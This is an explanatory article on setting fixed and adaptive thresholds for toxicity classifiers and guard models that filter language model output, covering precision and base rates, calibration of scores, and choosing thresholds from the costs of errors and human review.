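# Fixed and Adaptive Thresholds for Toxicity Filters on Generated Text

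## What does the threshold of a toxicity filter decide?

A toxicity filter checks what a language model has written before anyone reads it. A second model, the toxicity classifier, gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. Whoever runs the filter chooses a threshold on that scale, and the filter acts on every text that scores at or above it, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter. A fixed threshold is the same for all texts, uses and dates, while an adaptive threshold changes with the policy in force, the context, the group or language concerned, or recent data.

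The technique comes from moderating online comments. Its best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017 and which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but open classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data, such as Detoxify, preserve its notion of toxicity. A newer alternative is the guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe under a written policy.

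### The path of one output

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an insulting birthday rhyme, and the model writes four lines that get a toxicity score of 0.62 from the classifier. The filter flags the rhyme if its threshold is 0.5, but the user sees the same four lines if the threshold is 0.7.

The choice of what to do with a flagged text is separate from the choice of threshold. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, calls a classifier that checks a model's output an output guard, and the simplest kind blocks the text. According to Google's guide for developers, most popular chatbots then show a canned apology. Microsoft marks a filtered completion with a code and lets the application decide what to do next, though the application may have only part of the answer. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's own classifier, advises developers to treat the scores as signals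 for their own policy. An application can use them to hide a text or send it to a human reviewer. If the application streams its answers word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated, when the user may already have read it.

A flag can also send the request to another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity, where the stricter safeguards hinder some harmless users, so ChatGPT lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

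A filter can also have the model try again when it rejects a text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) built a filter that accepts a continuation if it scores below 0.01 and otherwise has the model generate another, up to four in all. If none of the four passes, the filter returns the one with the lowest score, so the reader sometimes gets a text that scores at or above the threshold. For example, if 70% of the continuations of a hostile prompt score 0.01 or more, four independent attempts all fail about 24% of the time (0.7 to the fourth power). The method still helped a good deal. Welbl and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective, a different classifier from the one in the filter. The chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31%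 for toxic ones.

The effect of a threshold also depends on how much text the classifier scores at once. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*, an output filter with a default threshold of 0.5, can score an answer whole or sentence by sentence. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag the answer, longer answers are more likely to be flagged. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless sentences, and its errors were independent, it would flag 9.5% of harmless twenty-sentence answers. Perspective, by contrast, scored only the first 501 characters of each input, as Hartmann and colleagues report, so abuse further down had no effect on the score.

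### What counts as toxic

The common working definition of toxicity, from Jigsaw's *How it Works*, covers language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Language model researchers adopted it partly to make their results comparable.

The definition requires both rudeness and an effect on the reader. Jigsaw's instructions to its human raters required only one of the two, so a rater could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Toxic comments also don't drive every reader away, since some stay to argue. Hartmann and colleagues doubt the effect itself, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

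People also disagree about particular texts. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that text about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women got higher toxicity ratings from raters outside those groups than from raters within them, so members of a targeted group do not always see more harm than outsiders do. When Welbl and colleagues had at least three raters judge each machine-written text, agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Language models also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two models that labelled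 the same set of responses as safe or unsafe contradicted each other on 10–20% of them.

A filter's error rates depend on whose labels they are measured against. A different panel of annotators would produce different error rates for the same filter at the same threshold.

### Four outcomes and a worked example

Once outputs are labeled as toxic or acceptable, each one falls into one of four categories. A true positive is a toxic text that the filter flags, and a false negative is a toxic text that it lets through. A false positive is an acceptable text that the filter flags, and a true negative is an acceptable text that it lets through.

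Both errors occur in practice. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which OLMo-2-7B let pass. The sentence contains no slur or swearword. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an error in the other direction. The new model scored worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful output, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations.

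Several rates summarise these outcomes. The base rate is the share of texts reaching the filter that are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Recall and the false positive rate together make up the operating point of a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only if both are high.

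The following numbers are invented. A chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 5,000 are toxic, a base rate of 0.5%. Its operator can set the filter to a strict threshold, A, or a more lenient one, B.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Toxic texts caught | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Toxic texts missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable texts wrongly flagged | 49,750 | 4,975 |
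| Precision | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

More than nine in ten of the texts that threshold A flags are acceptable, even though its two percentages look excellent. There are 199 acceptable texts for every toxic one, so the 5% of acceptable texts that it flags is about ten times as many as all the toxic texts. Going from A to B lets 750 more toxic texts through and releases 44,775 acceptable ones, about 60 for each additional miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which F1 does not take into account.

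The dependence on the base rate follows from Bayes' rule. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If half of all outputs were toxic, threshold A would have a precision of 95%. A test set with equal numbers of toxic and acceptable texts will make almost any filter look precise. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applied the same formula to language models that look for hidden manipulation in text, and found that precision collapsed when only 5% of the texts contained manipulation. High recall can also hide heavy over-flagging. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models that judged single sentences often had a recall above 85% and a precision below 30%. They often called 60–70% of the sentences harmful, when the true share was between 10% and 40%.

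Base rates for real chatbots are hard to measure. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify, with a strict threshold of 0.1, flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' turns, and OpenAI's moderation model flagged 3.2%. Both figures include false positives, so neither is a base rate. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 turns in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy before any filter acts. Harassment is narrower than toxicity, and an automatic grader supplied the labels. Still, if the base rate in the example were that low, precision would be about 0.16% at threshold A and 1.4% at threshold B.

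### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Raising the threshold can only remove texts from the flagged set. The false positive rate falls when acceptable texts are removed, and recall falls when toxic ones are. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. No change to the threshold reduces both false positives and missed toxic texts, because the classifier's scores rank the texts and the threshold only sets the cutoff. Precision usually rises with the threshold, but it can fall at some steps.

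In *AI Security Literacy*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested a scam-message filter on 1,673 texts. At a threshold of 0.3, the filter raised 15 false alarms and missed 18 scams. At 0.7, it raised 2 false alarms and missed 36 scams. They also found that, of 19,906 web text fragments with toxicity scores, 35.6% would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.3 and 12.4% at 0.7. About a tenth of the fragments scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where a modest change in the threshold can reverse the label.

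A better classifier ranks fewer acceptable texts above toxic ones, and can reduce both kinds of error at once. This can be seen only by comparing classifiers at equal strictness. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) ran seven classifiers at their usual thresholds and then at thresholds where each flagged the same share of comments as the reference labels marked as toxic. In the invented example, threshold B flags 8,975 texts, of which 4,000 are toxic. If a better classifier also flagged 8,975 texts, but 4,500 of them were toxic, it would miss 500 toxic texts instead of 1,000 and wrongly flag 4,475 acceptable ones instead of 4,975. An operator would prefer it however they weighed the two kinds of error.

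Recent language models differ widely in how many acceptable texts they flag. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human raters flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Gemma 3 flagged 28% or 55% of the same posts, depending on the examples in its instructions, while Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6%. Even if Gemma 3 caught every toxic post when it flagged 55%, its precision would be about 4%.

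Replacing a classifier does not always bring this kind of improvement. The four guard models in *Safety-Flag* raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. An operator who looked only at false alarms would see such a replacement as an improvement, even though it may have the same effect as a more lenient threshold.

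### Three ways for a threshold to adapt

An adaptive threshold can vary with the policy of the company using the filter. Microsoft lets customers choose whether its filter blocks harmful text from low severity upwards, from medium upwards, or only at high severity. Customers with special approval can switch the filter off or have it annotate texts without blocking any. The same text can therefore pass in one company's product and be blocked in another's because their policies differ. Microsoft's levels measure how harmful a text is, whereas a classifier's score usually expresses its confidence that the text is toxic at all.

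A threshold can also vary by context or group, so that one product treats the same words differently depending on the reader, the writer or the language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "more restrictive thresholds" for users OpenAI believes are under 18, in areas such as sexual content and eating disorders. These thresholds are limits in a written policy, which OpenAI enforces partly by training the model itself, and they need not correspond to a number on a classifier's scale.

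Adapting the threshold over time addresses a different problem, since the texts and the classifier may both change while the policy stays the same. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT conversations, reports that the share of chatbot turns that classifiers flagged as toxic dropped in mid-2023, and attributes this mainly to an OpenAI model update. When a smaller share of the texts is toxic, precision falls even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

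Changing the classifier can greatly change what a filter blocks, even if the threshold stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A filter with a fixed threshold would have become much more lenient on such texts without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI plans to upgrade the model behind its moderation service continuously, and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores.

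## What does a toxicity score of 0.5 mean?

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text, and counted a text as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. Later studies adopted this threshold along with the rest of the paper's procedure. The paper treated the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrates it. If the score is read this way, a text that scores 0.5 is as likely to be toxic as not.

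### The benchmark behind the cut-off

To create the benchmark's prompts, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. This gave them far more toxic sentences than a random sample would. They then cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored both halves separately. Only 21,744 of the roughly 100,000 prompts counted as toxic, because a sentence's toxicity was usually in only one half.

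A model under test writes 25 continuations for each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Perspective scores them all. Gehman and colleagues defined two metrics:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

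HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, later added the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Suppose one continuation of a prompt scores 0.8 and the other 24 score 0.1. The maximum is 0.8 and the prompt counts fully towards the toxicity probability, but the toxic fraction for this prompt is 4%.

Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher, so it can be high even when few continuations reach that score. GPT-3's toxicity probability was 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.50 on non-toxic ones. If every continuation had the same independent chance of reaching 0.5, a chance of 2.7% would be enough to produce the 0.50 figure.

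Three of the researchers also checked Perspective by hand. Their judgments agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but one would expect a drop because Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia and news sites rather than machine-written text.

### Certainty and severity

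A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic. As Welbl and colleagues point out, a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 therefore means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is more severely toxic. For example, an obvious insult might score 0.95 and a veiled death threat 0.6.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the score changes but the severity does not. Perspective gave the word "nobody" with a swearword inserted inside it a score of 0.21 when there were no spaces around the swearword, and 0.93 when there were.

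Gehman and colleagues take a higher expected maximum toxicity on their benchmark to mean that a model's worst outputs are more toxic. But unless the classifier's developers trained its scores to track severity, a higher value shows only that the classifier was more certain that those outputs were toxic.

The probability could also refer to either the share of readers who would find a text toxic or the chance that a panel of raters would label it toxic. A GitHub user quotes Perspective's documentation as saying that 8 out of 10 people would perceive a comment with a score of 0.8 as toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of toxic tweets, interprets the scores in roughly the same way. But if 80% of people find a comment toxic, the majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it toxic about 94% of the time. Scores above 0.5 that correctly predicted the share of readers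 would therefore look too low when checked against majority votes.

### Calibrated on what?

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues call them calibrated. Gehman and colleagues refer to Jigsaw's use of isotonic regression, which replaces a classifier's raw outputs with the observed share of toxic texts at each level and ensures that a higher output never gets a lower score. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated and argue that they don't match the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or the agreement among raters. They cite technical documentation in which Jigsaw reports normalising the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts.

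A score of 0.5 can mean different probabilities of toxicity in different datasets. Isotonic regression calibrates a classifier for data like the data used to fit the regression. If that data is evenly split between toxic and non-toxic texts, half of the texts that score 0.5 in a similar dataset would be toxic. In ordinary traffic, where toxic texts are much rarer, a text with the same score is much less likely to be toxic.

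The size of the correction follows from Bayes' rule. Write s for the score, π for the base rate, and p for the actual chance that a text is toxic. The odds of toxicity after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often toxic texts get that score than acceptable texts do. In an even split the odds beforehand are 1, so if the scores are calibrated there, the odds given by the score are the likelihood ratio:

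s/(1 − s) = P(score | toxic) / P(score | acceptable)

In real traffic the odds beforehand are π/(1 − π). Multiplying the two gives

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

If a text scores 0.9 and the base rate of toxicity is 1%, the odds that the text is toxic are 9 × 1/99, or about 0.091. The probability that it is toxic is therefore 0.091/1.091, or about 8%.

| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.5% |
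|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 33% |

A text that scores 0.5 is as likely to be toxic as the average text that reaches the filter, so its chance of being toxic is the base rate, π. A text has an even chance of being toxic when it scores 1 − π, which is 0.99 if the base rate is 1%. The correction for the base rate changes the estimated chance that each text is toxic but not the order of the texts, so a threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected score still flags the same ones.

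The formula assumes that toxic and acceptable texts each have the same distribution of scores in the new setting as in Jigsaw's dataset. This assumption can fail for text generated by language models. Welbl and colleagues found that after they applied strong measures against toxicity, human raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be acceptable. A lower base rate of toxicity would produce some of this effect. But mentions of identity groups were disproportionately common among the false positives, which suggests that the acceptable texts also differed in kind from those in Jigsaw's data.

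### Checking the scores against human raters

*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of Perspective's calibration. The researchers collected 8.93 million tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 UK general election and sampled 1,000 evenly across the range of scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet without seeing its score, and individual annotators called between 12 and 103 tweets toxic. The researchers then fitted a curve to predict the majority vote from the score. On that curve, a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of only about 0.2.

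The base-rate formula gives the same result if about 10% of the tweets were toxic. Vidgen and colleagues did not estimate the base rate from a random sample, so an even split is only a possible explanation for the gap. The distinction between readers and panels cannot explain the gap, because it would make the scores look too low, and they were much too high. Each annotator's own labels also gave lower probabilities than the scores.

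Kumar and colleagues' survey shows that the base rate is only part of the explanation. They grouped comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan by Perspective score and counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. About 19% of comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 were toxic, 37% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 51% of those above 0.9. If we take each band's midpoint as the score, the formula fits the lowest of these bands with a base rate of about 16% and the highest with a base rate of about 5%, so no single base rate fits all three. Part of the gap between the scores and these percentages may come from the definition of toxic, since comments with a median rating of "slightly toxic" counted as acceptable.

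An operator can measure what the scores mean for their own texts by sampling evenly across the scores, having people label the sample, and fitting a curve, as Vidgen and colleagues did. In Vidgen and colleagues' data, the gain from more labels was slowing by 1,000 tweets. They tested the method by fitting the curve on 80% of the labelled tweets and applying it to the rest. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Always predicting 0.5 would also have scored 0.25.

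Recalibration allows the classifier's scores to be read as probabilities, although it does not make the classifier better at telling toxic texts from acceptable ones. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, an analyst can estimate that about 10 of them are toxic without choosing a threshold. Counting the tweets above a threshold can give very different results depending on the threshold. For example, Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

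### Retraining and closure

A curve fitted to one version of a classifier may not fit the next. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the rescoring of the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts mentioned earlier. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When the researchers sent the same prompts to Perspective in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report the drop as 49%, the figure given earlier, but the two counts give 46%.

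The scores of whole sentences also shifted. Gehman and colleagues had drawn 25,000 sentences from the top quarter of the scale, but only 5,228 sentences now scored that high. Vidgen and colleagues had understood Jigsaw's calibration as mainly a way to keep 0.8 useful as a moderation cut-off when the model changed, but for these sentences, at least, a score in that range did not keep its meaning.

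Old scores also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM had tested 37 models at different times and kept the scores from each test. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, with 1st the least toxic, although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

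The split between toxic and non-toxic prompts also depends on Perspective. Researchers who rescored the continuations but kept the old prompt labels got lower toxicity figures than if they had rescored both. Many prompts that the old version had labeled toxic scored low on the new one, and including them lowered the average for the toxic group.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones. Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to rescore texts with it, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores as a fixed baseline for later classifiers, but they can't use the archive to score new texts.

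A threshold of 0.5 on Perspective is not necessarily equivalent to 0.5 on another classifier. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Perspective's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with the highest score from OpenAI's moderation service. A high correlation means that the scores tend to rise together, but two classifiers with highly correlated scores can still flag very different numbers of texts at 0.5. A reply in the GitHub discussion describes Detoxify's scores as probabilities and suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7, then adjusting it for the use and the tolerance for each kind of error.

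Detoxify's scores also bunch near the top of the scale. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four language models each continue 30,000 of the benchmark's prompts and scored the results with Detoxify. Three continuations by Mistral-Nemo scored between 0.995 and 0.998. They were a fictional character's threat of murder, a football supporter's rant about a losing team, and a quarrel on a bus or similar vehicle, with the insults in quotation marks.

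 All three contain swearwords, but they differ greatly in severity, and no practical threshold would separate them.

For statistical work, Zhou proposes converting each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the scores crowded near 0 and 1. For example, 0.995 becomes 5.3 and 0.998 becomes 6.2. The conversion keeps the texts in the same order, so it can't help a filter that has ranked a rant alongside a threat.

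### How guard models produce a probability

A guard model gives its verdict in words, typically "safe" or "unsafe", and has no separate output for a score. But before a language model writes a word, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, also called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn these numbers into a probability. One takes the logits of the two verdicts, ignores all other tokens, and computes

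p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if the "unsafe" logit is higher by 2, it is 0.88. Choosing the verdict with the higher logit is therefore the same as using a threshold of 0.5. The formula doesn't ensure that 88% of the texts with a score of 0.88 are unsafe.

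Liu and colleagues tested this for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a model's confidence in its verdicts with how often they are right. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of texts:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

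Here n_m is the number of texts in bin m, and N is the total number of texts. If a guard model classified 1,000 texts, each with 95% confidence, and got 800 right, its ECE would be 15%.

On model outputs, the average expected calibration error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a Llama-based classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models. On users' prompts, it ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. The classifiers were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Across successive versions of Llama Guard, the error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 22.9% to 16.1%, but the error on outputs did not improve, going from 22.7% to 23.2% to 24.0%.

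Accurate guard models were not always well calibrated. On prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. On responses to such prompts, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% when Llama 2 wrote them and 49.4% when Solar did. Changing the chatbot may therefore change what a filter's scores mean, even if the guard model stays the same.

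One possible cause, which matters especially for output filters, is that a model's score for an answer can largely reflect the user's prompt. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answer with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave this empty answer an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16.4% after an unsafe one.

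A common fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a constant T before computing the probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer flag that text. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags the same texts as before, because scaling doesn't move any score across 0.5. Choosing T requires labelled examples. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE on outputs for eight of the nine models, usually by a few points. The exception was MD-Judge, the best calibrated model before scaling, whose average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

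*Safety-Flag* later found similar problems in general-purpose language models used as moderators, with ECEs ranging from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of only 0.030 on harmful items, but 0.730 on the harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. A model that confidently flags too much will be right about most harmful texts, so it will look well calibrated on them. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite pattern, and it missed more harmful items than any other model despite its low overall ECE.

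*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for a new guard model, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest among the models it compares. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in the same tests, but their confidence was less reliable. The study also counts wrong verdicts made with more than 90% confidence. A filter that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers will never send them these errors.

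*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to predict how often a partly written answer will turn out unsafe, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. To create the training targets, the researchers sampled many continuations from the same point in an answer and estimated how often the result was unsafe. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.5 means that about half of the chatbot's possible answers from that point would be unsafe. The score therefore describes what the chatbot may write next rather than the text it has already written.

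## Which threshold is best, given what each error costs?

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on the cost of a false positive, c_FP, and the cost of a false negative, c_FN. Elkan (2001) gives the standard account of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The costs can be measured in money, but also in wasted time or the severity of an illness.

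### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a text has probability p of being toxic. Letting it through does harm only if it is toxic, so the expected cost is p × c_FN. Blocking it does harm only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Blocking is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. Standard learning algorithms use this threshold implicitly because they maximise accuracy, which counts every error equally. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives an example in which a miss is three times as bad as a false positive, which makes the best threshold 1/4. If a miss is 60 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/61, or about 1.6%, and the filter should block many texts that are probably acceptable. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment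 that is most likely legitimate.

The p in the rule is the probability that a text in the filter's traffic is toxic. A score calibrated on an even split of toxic and acceptable texts therefore needs the base-rate correction first. With a base rate of 0.5%, a p of 1.6% corresponds to a score of about 0.77 on that scale. For classifiers that rank texts well but exaggerate their probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the equivalent threshold by experiment. An operator can try each threshold on a labelled sample and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

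### Pricing thresholds A and B

In the invented example of a million outputs, threshold A does less total harm than B only if a miss is more than about 60 times (44,775/750) as bad as a wrongful block. The table gives total harm, with one wrongful block as the unit.

| Cost of one miss | No filter | Threshold B | Threshold A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,975 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 14,975 | 52,250 |
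| 60 | 300,000 | 64,975 | 64,750 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 104,975 | 74,750 |

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, having no filter does less harm than using either threshold. Threshold B becomes better than no filter once a miss is more than about 1.24 times as bad as a wrongful block.

The break-even point equals the difference in false positive rate divided by the difference in recall, times (1 − b)/b, where b is the base rate. Here that is 0.045/0.15 × 199, or 59.7. At a base rate of 5% it would be 5.7, and at the 8.6 per 100,000 that OpenAI forecast for harassment it would be about 3,500. The rarer toxic texts are, the more harmful a missed one must be to justify the stricter threshold.

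*Safety-Flag* uses the same calculation to compare moderation models. When misses and false alarms cost the same and at most 5% of texts are harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the language models compared, because it raises few false alarms, even though it misses 54% of harmful texts. But at 5%, it would cost 0.12 per text, in units of one error, while letting everything through would cost 0.05. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, models that miss fewer harmful texts do better.

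### Asking people what errors cost

In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the costs directly. They showed people 40 tweets, half of them hateful, along with a fictional social network's decision about each, and asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with it. One group of 68 people could answer with any number, and the researchers rescaled the answers in a way that kept the ratios between them meaningful. Missing a hateful tweet scored −28.08, flagging a harmless one −16.69, and sending a tweet to a human moderator −4.82.

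A miss was therefore about 1.7 times as bad as a false positive, which gives a threshold of 0.37. The paper's own figures show that users mind misses more, although its discussion says the opposite. At a ratio of 1.7, B's errors do less total harm in the million-output example than those of A or no filter. However, the ratio comes from a small survey about social media posts, and people may feel differently about a chatbot's answers.

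The participants also gave credit for correct decisions: 36.32 for leaving a harmless tweet alone and 18.15 for catching a hateful one. If this credit counts, the cost of an error is the difference in value between the right and the wrong decision. That difference is 53.01 for a harmless tweet and 46.23 for a hateful one, so the threshold rises to 53.01/99.24, or 0.53. The same answers therefore support a threshold below 0.5 if only errors count, and above 0.5 if correct decisions count too. Lammerts and colleagues consider it more important to penalise errors than to reward correct decisions.

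### How the action changes the cost

A false positive does less harm if the user still gets something useful. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged different ways of handling potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. If c_FP is proportional to these perceptions, such partial answers more than halve it. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 40 flat refusals should prefer threshold B when the filter refuses. If the filter gives partial answers instead, a miss is as bad as more than 80 false positives, and the operator should prefer A.

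The threshold can be lower if the filter regenerates a flagged answer instead of refusing to show it. Suppose that refusing to show an acceptable answer carries a loss of 1, showing a toxic answer a loss of 20, and generating a new answer a loss of 0.1 in time and computing. If p is the probability that the answer is toxic, refusing is worthwhile when p is at least 1/21, or 4.8%. If the new answer is sure to be acceptable and just as useful, regenerating is worthwhile when 20p is at least 0.1, which means p is at least 0.5%.

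But the new answer may also be toxic, with probability q. If the filter does not check it, regenerating is worthwhile only when p is at least q + 0.5%. For an ordinary request, q may be close to zero, so a very strict threshold makes sense. For a hostile prompt with a q of 30%, regenerating has an expected cost of 6.1, while refusing never costs more than 1. An operator might therefore regenerate answers to ordinary requests and refuse hostile ones.

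*MultiRisk* (2025) describes a system with several filters in sequence, each with its own score, threshold and action. The system applies the action of the first filter that catches a text. Each action has its own cost to the provider, which can be constant or depend on the text. If it depends on the text, another model can estimate it.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can also send a text to a human reviewer at a cost of c_R. If the reviewer always decides correctly, there are three expected costs to compare: p × c_FN for letting the text through, (1 − p) × c_FP for blocking it, and c_R for review. Review is cheaper than letting the text through when p is above c_R/c_FN, and cheaper than blocking it when p is below 1 − c_R/c_FP. This gives two thresholds:

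- Let the text through if p < c_R/c_FN.
- Send it to a reviewer if c_R/c_FN ≤ p ≤ 1 − c_R/c_FP.
- Block it if p > 1 − c_R/c_FP.

If a false positive costs 1, a miss 20 and a review 0.4, people would review texts with a probability of being toxic between 2% and 60%. Without review, the filter would use a single threshold of 4.8%. The review range extends much further above this threshold than below it because a false positive costs less than a miss, so it must be more likely before review is worthwhile (40%, compared with 2% for a miss).

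As Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out, the band exists only if

c_R < c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the expected cost of an automatic decision at the single threshold, where that cost is highest. If a review costs more than this, no text is worth reviewing. The limit is 0.95 in the example above and 0.5 when both errors cost 1. The equal-cost case is Chow's rule of 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates it with a review cost of 0.2, so people check everything with a probability between 20% and 80%.

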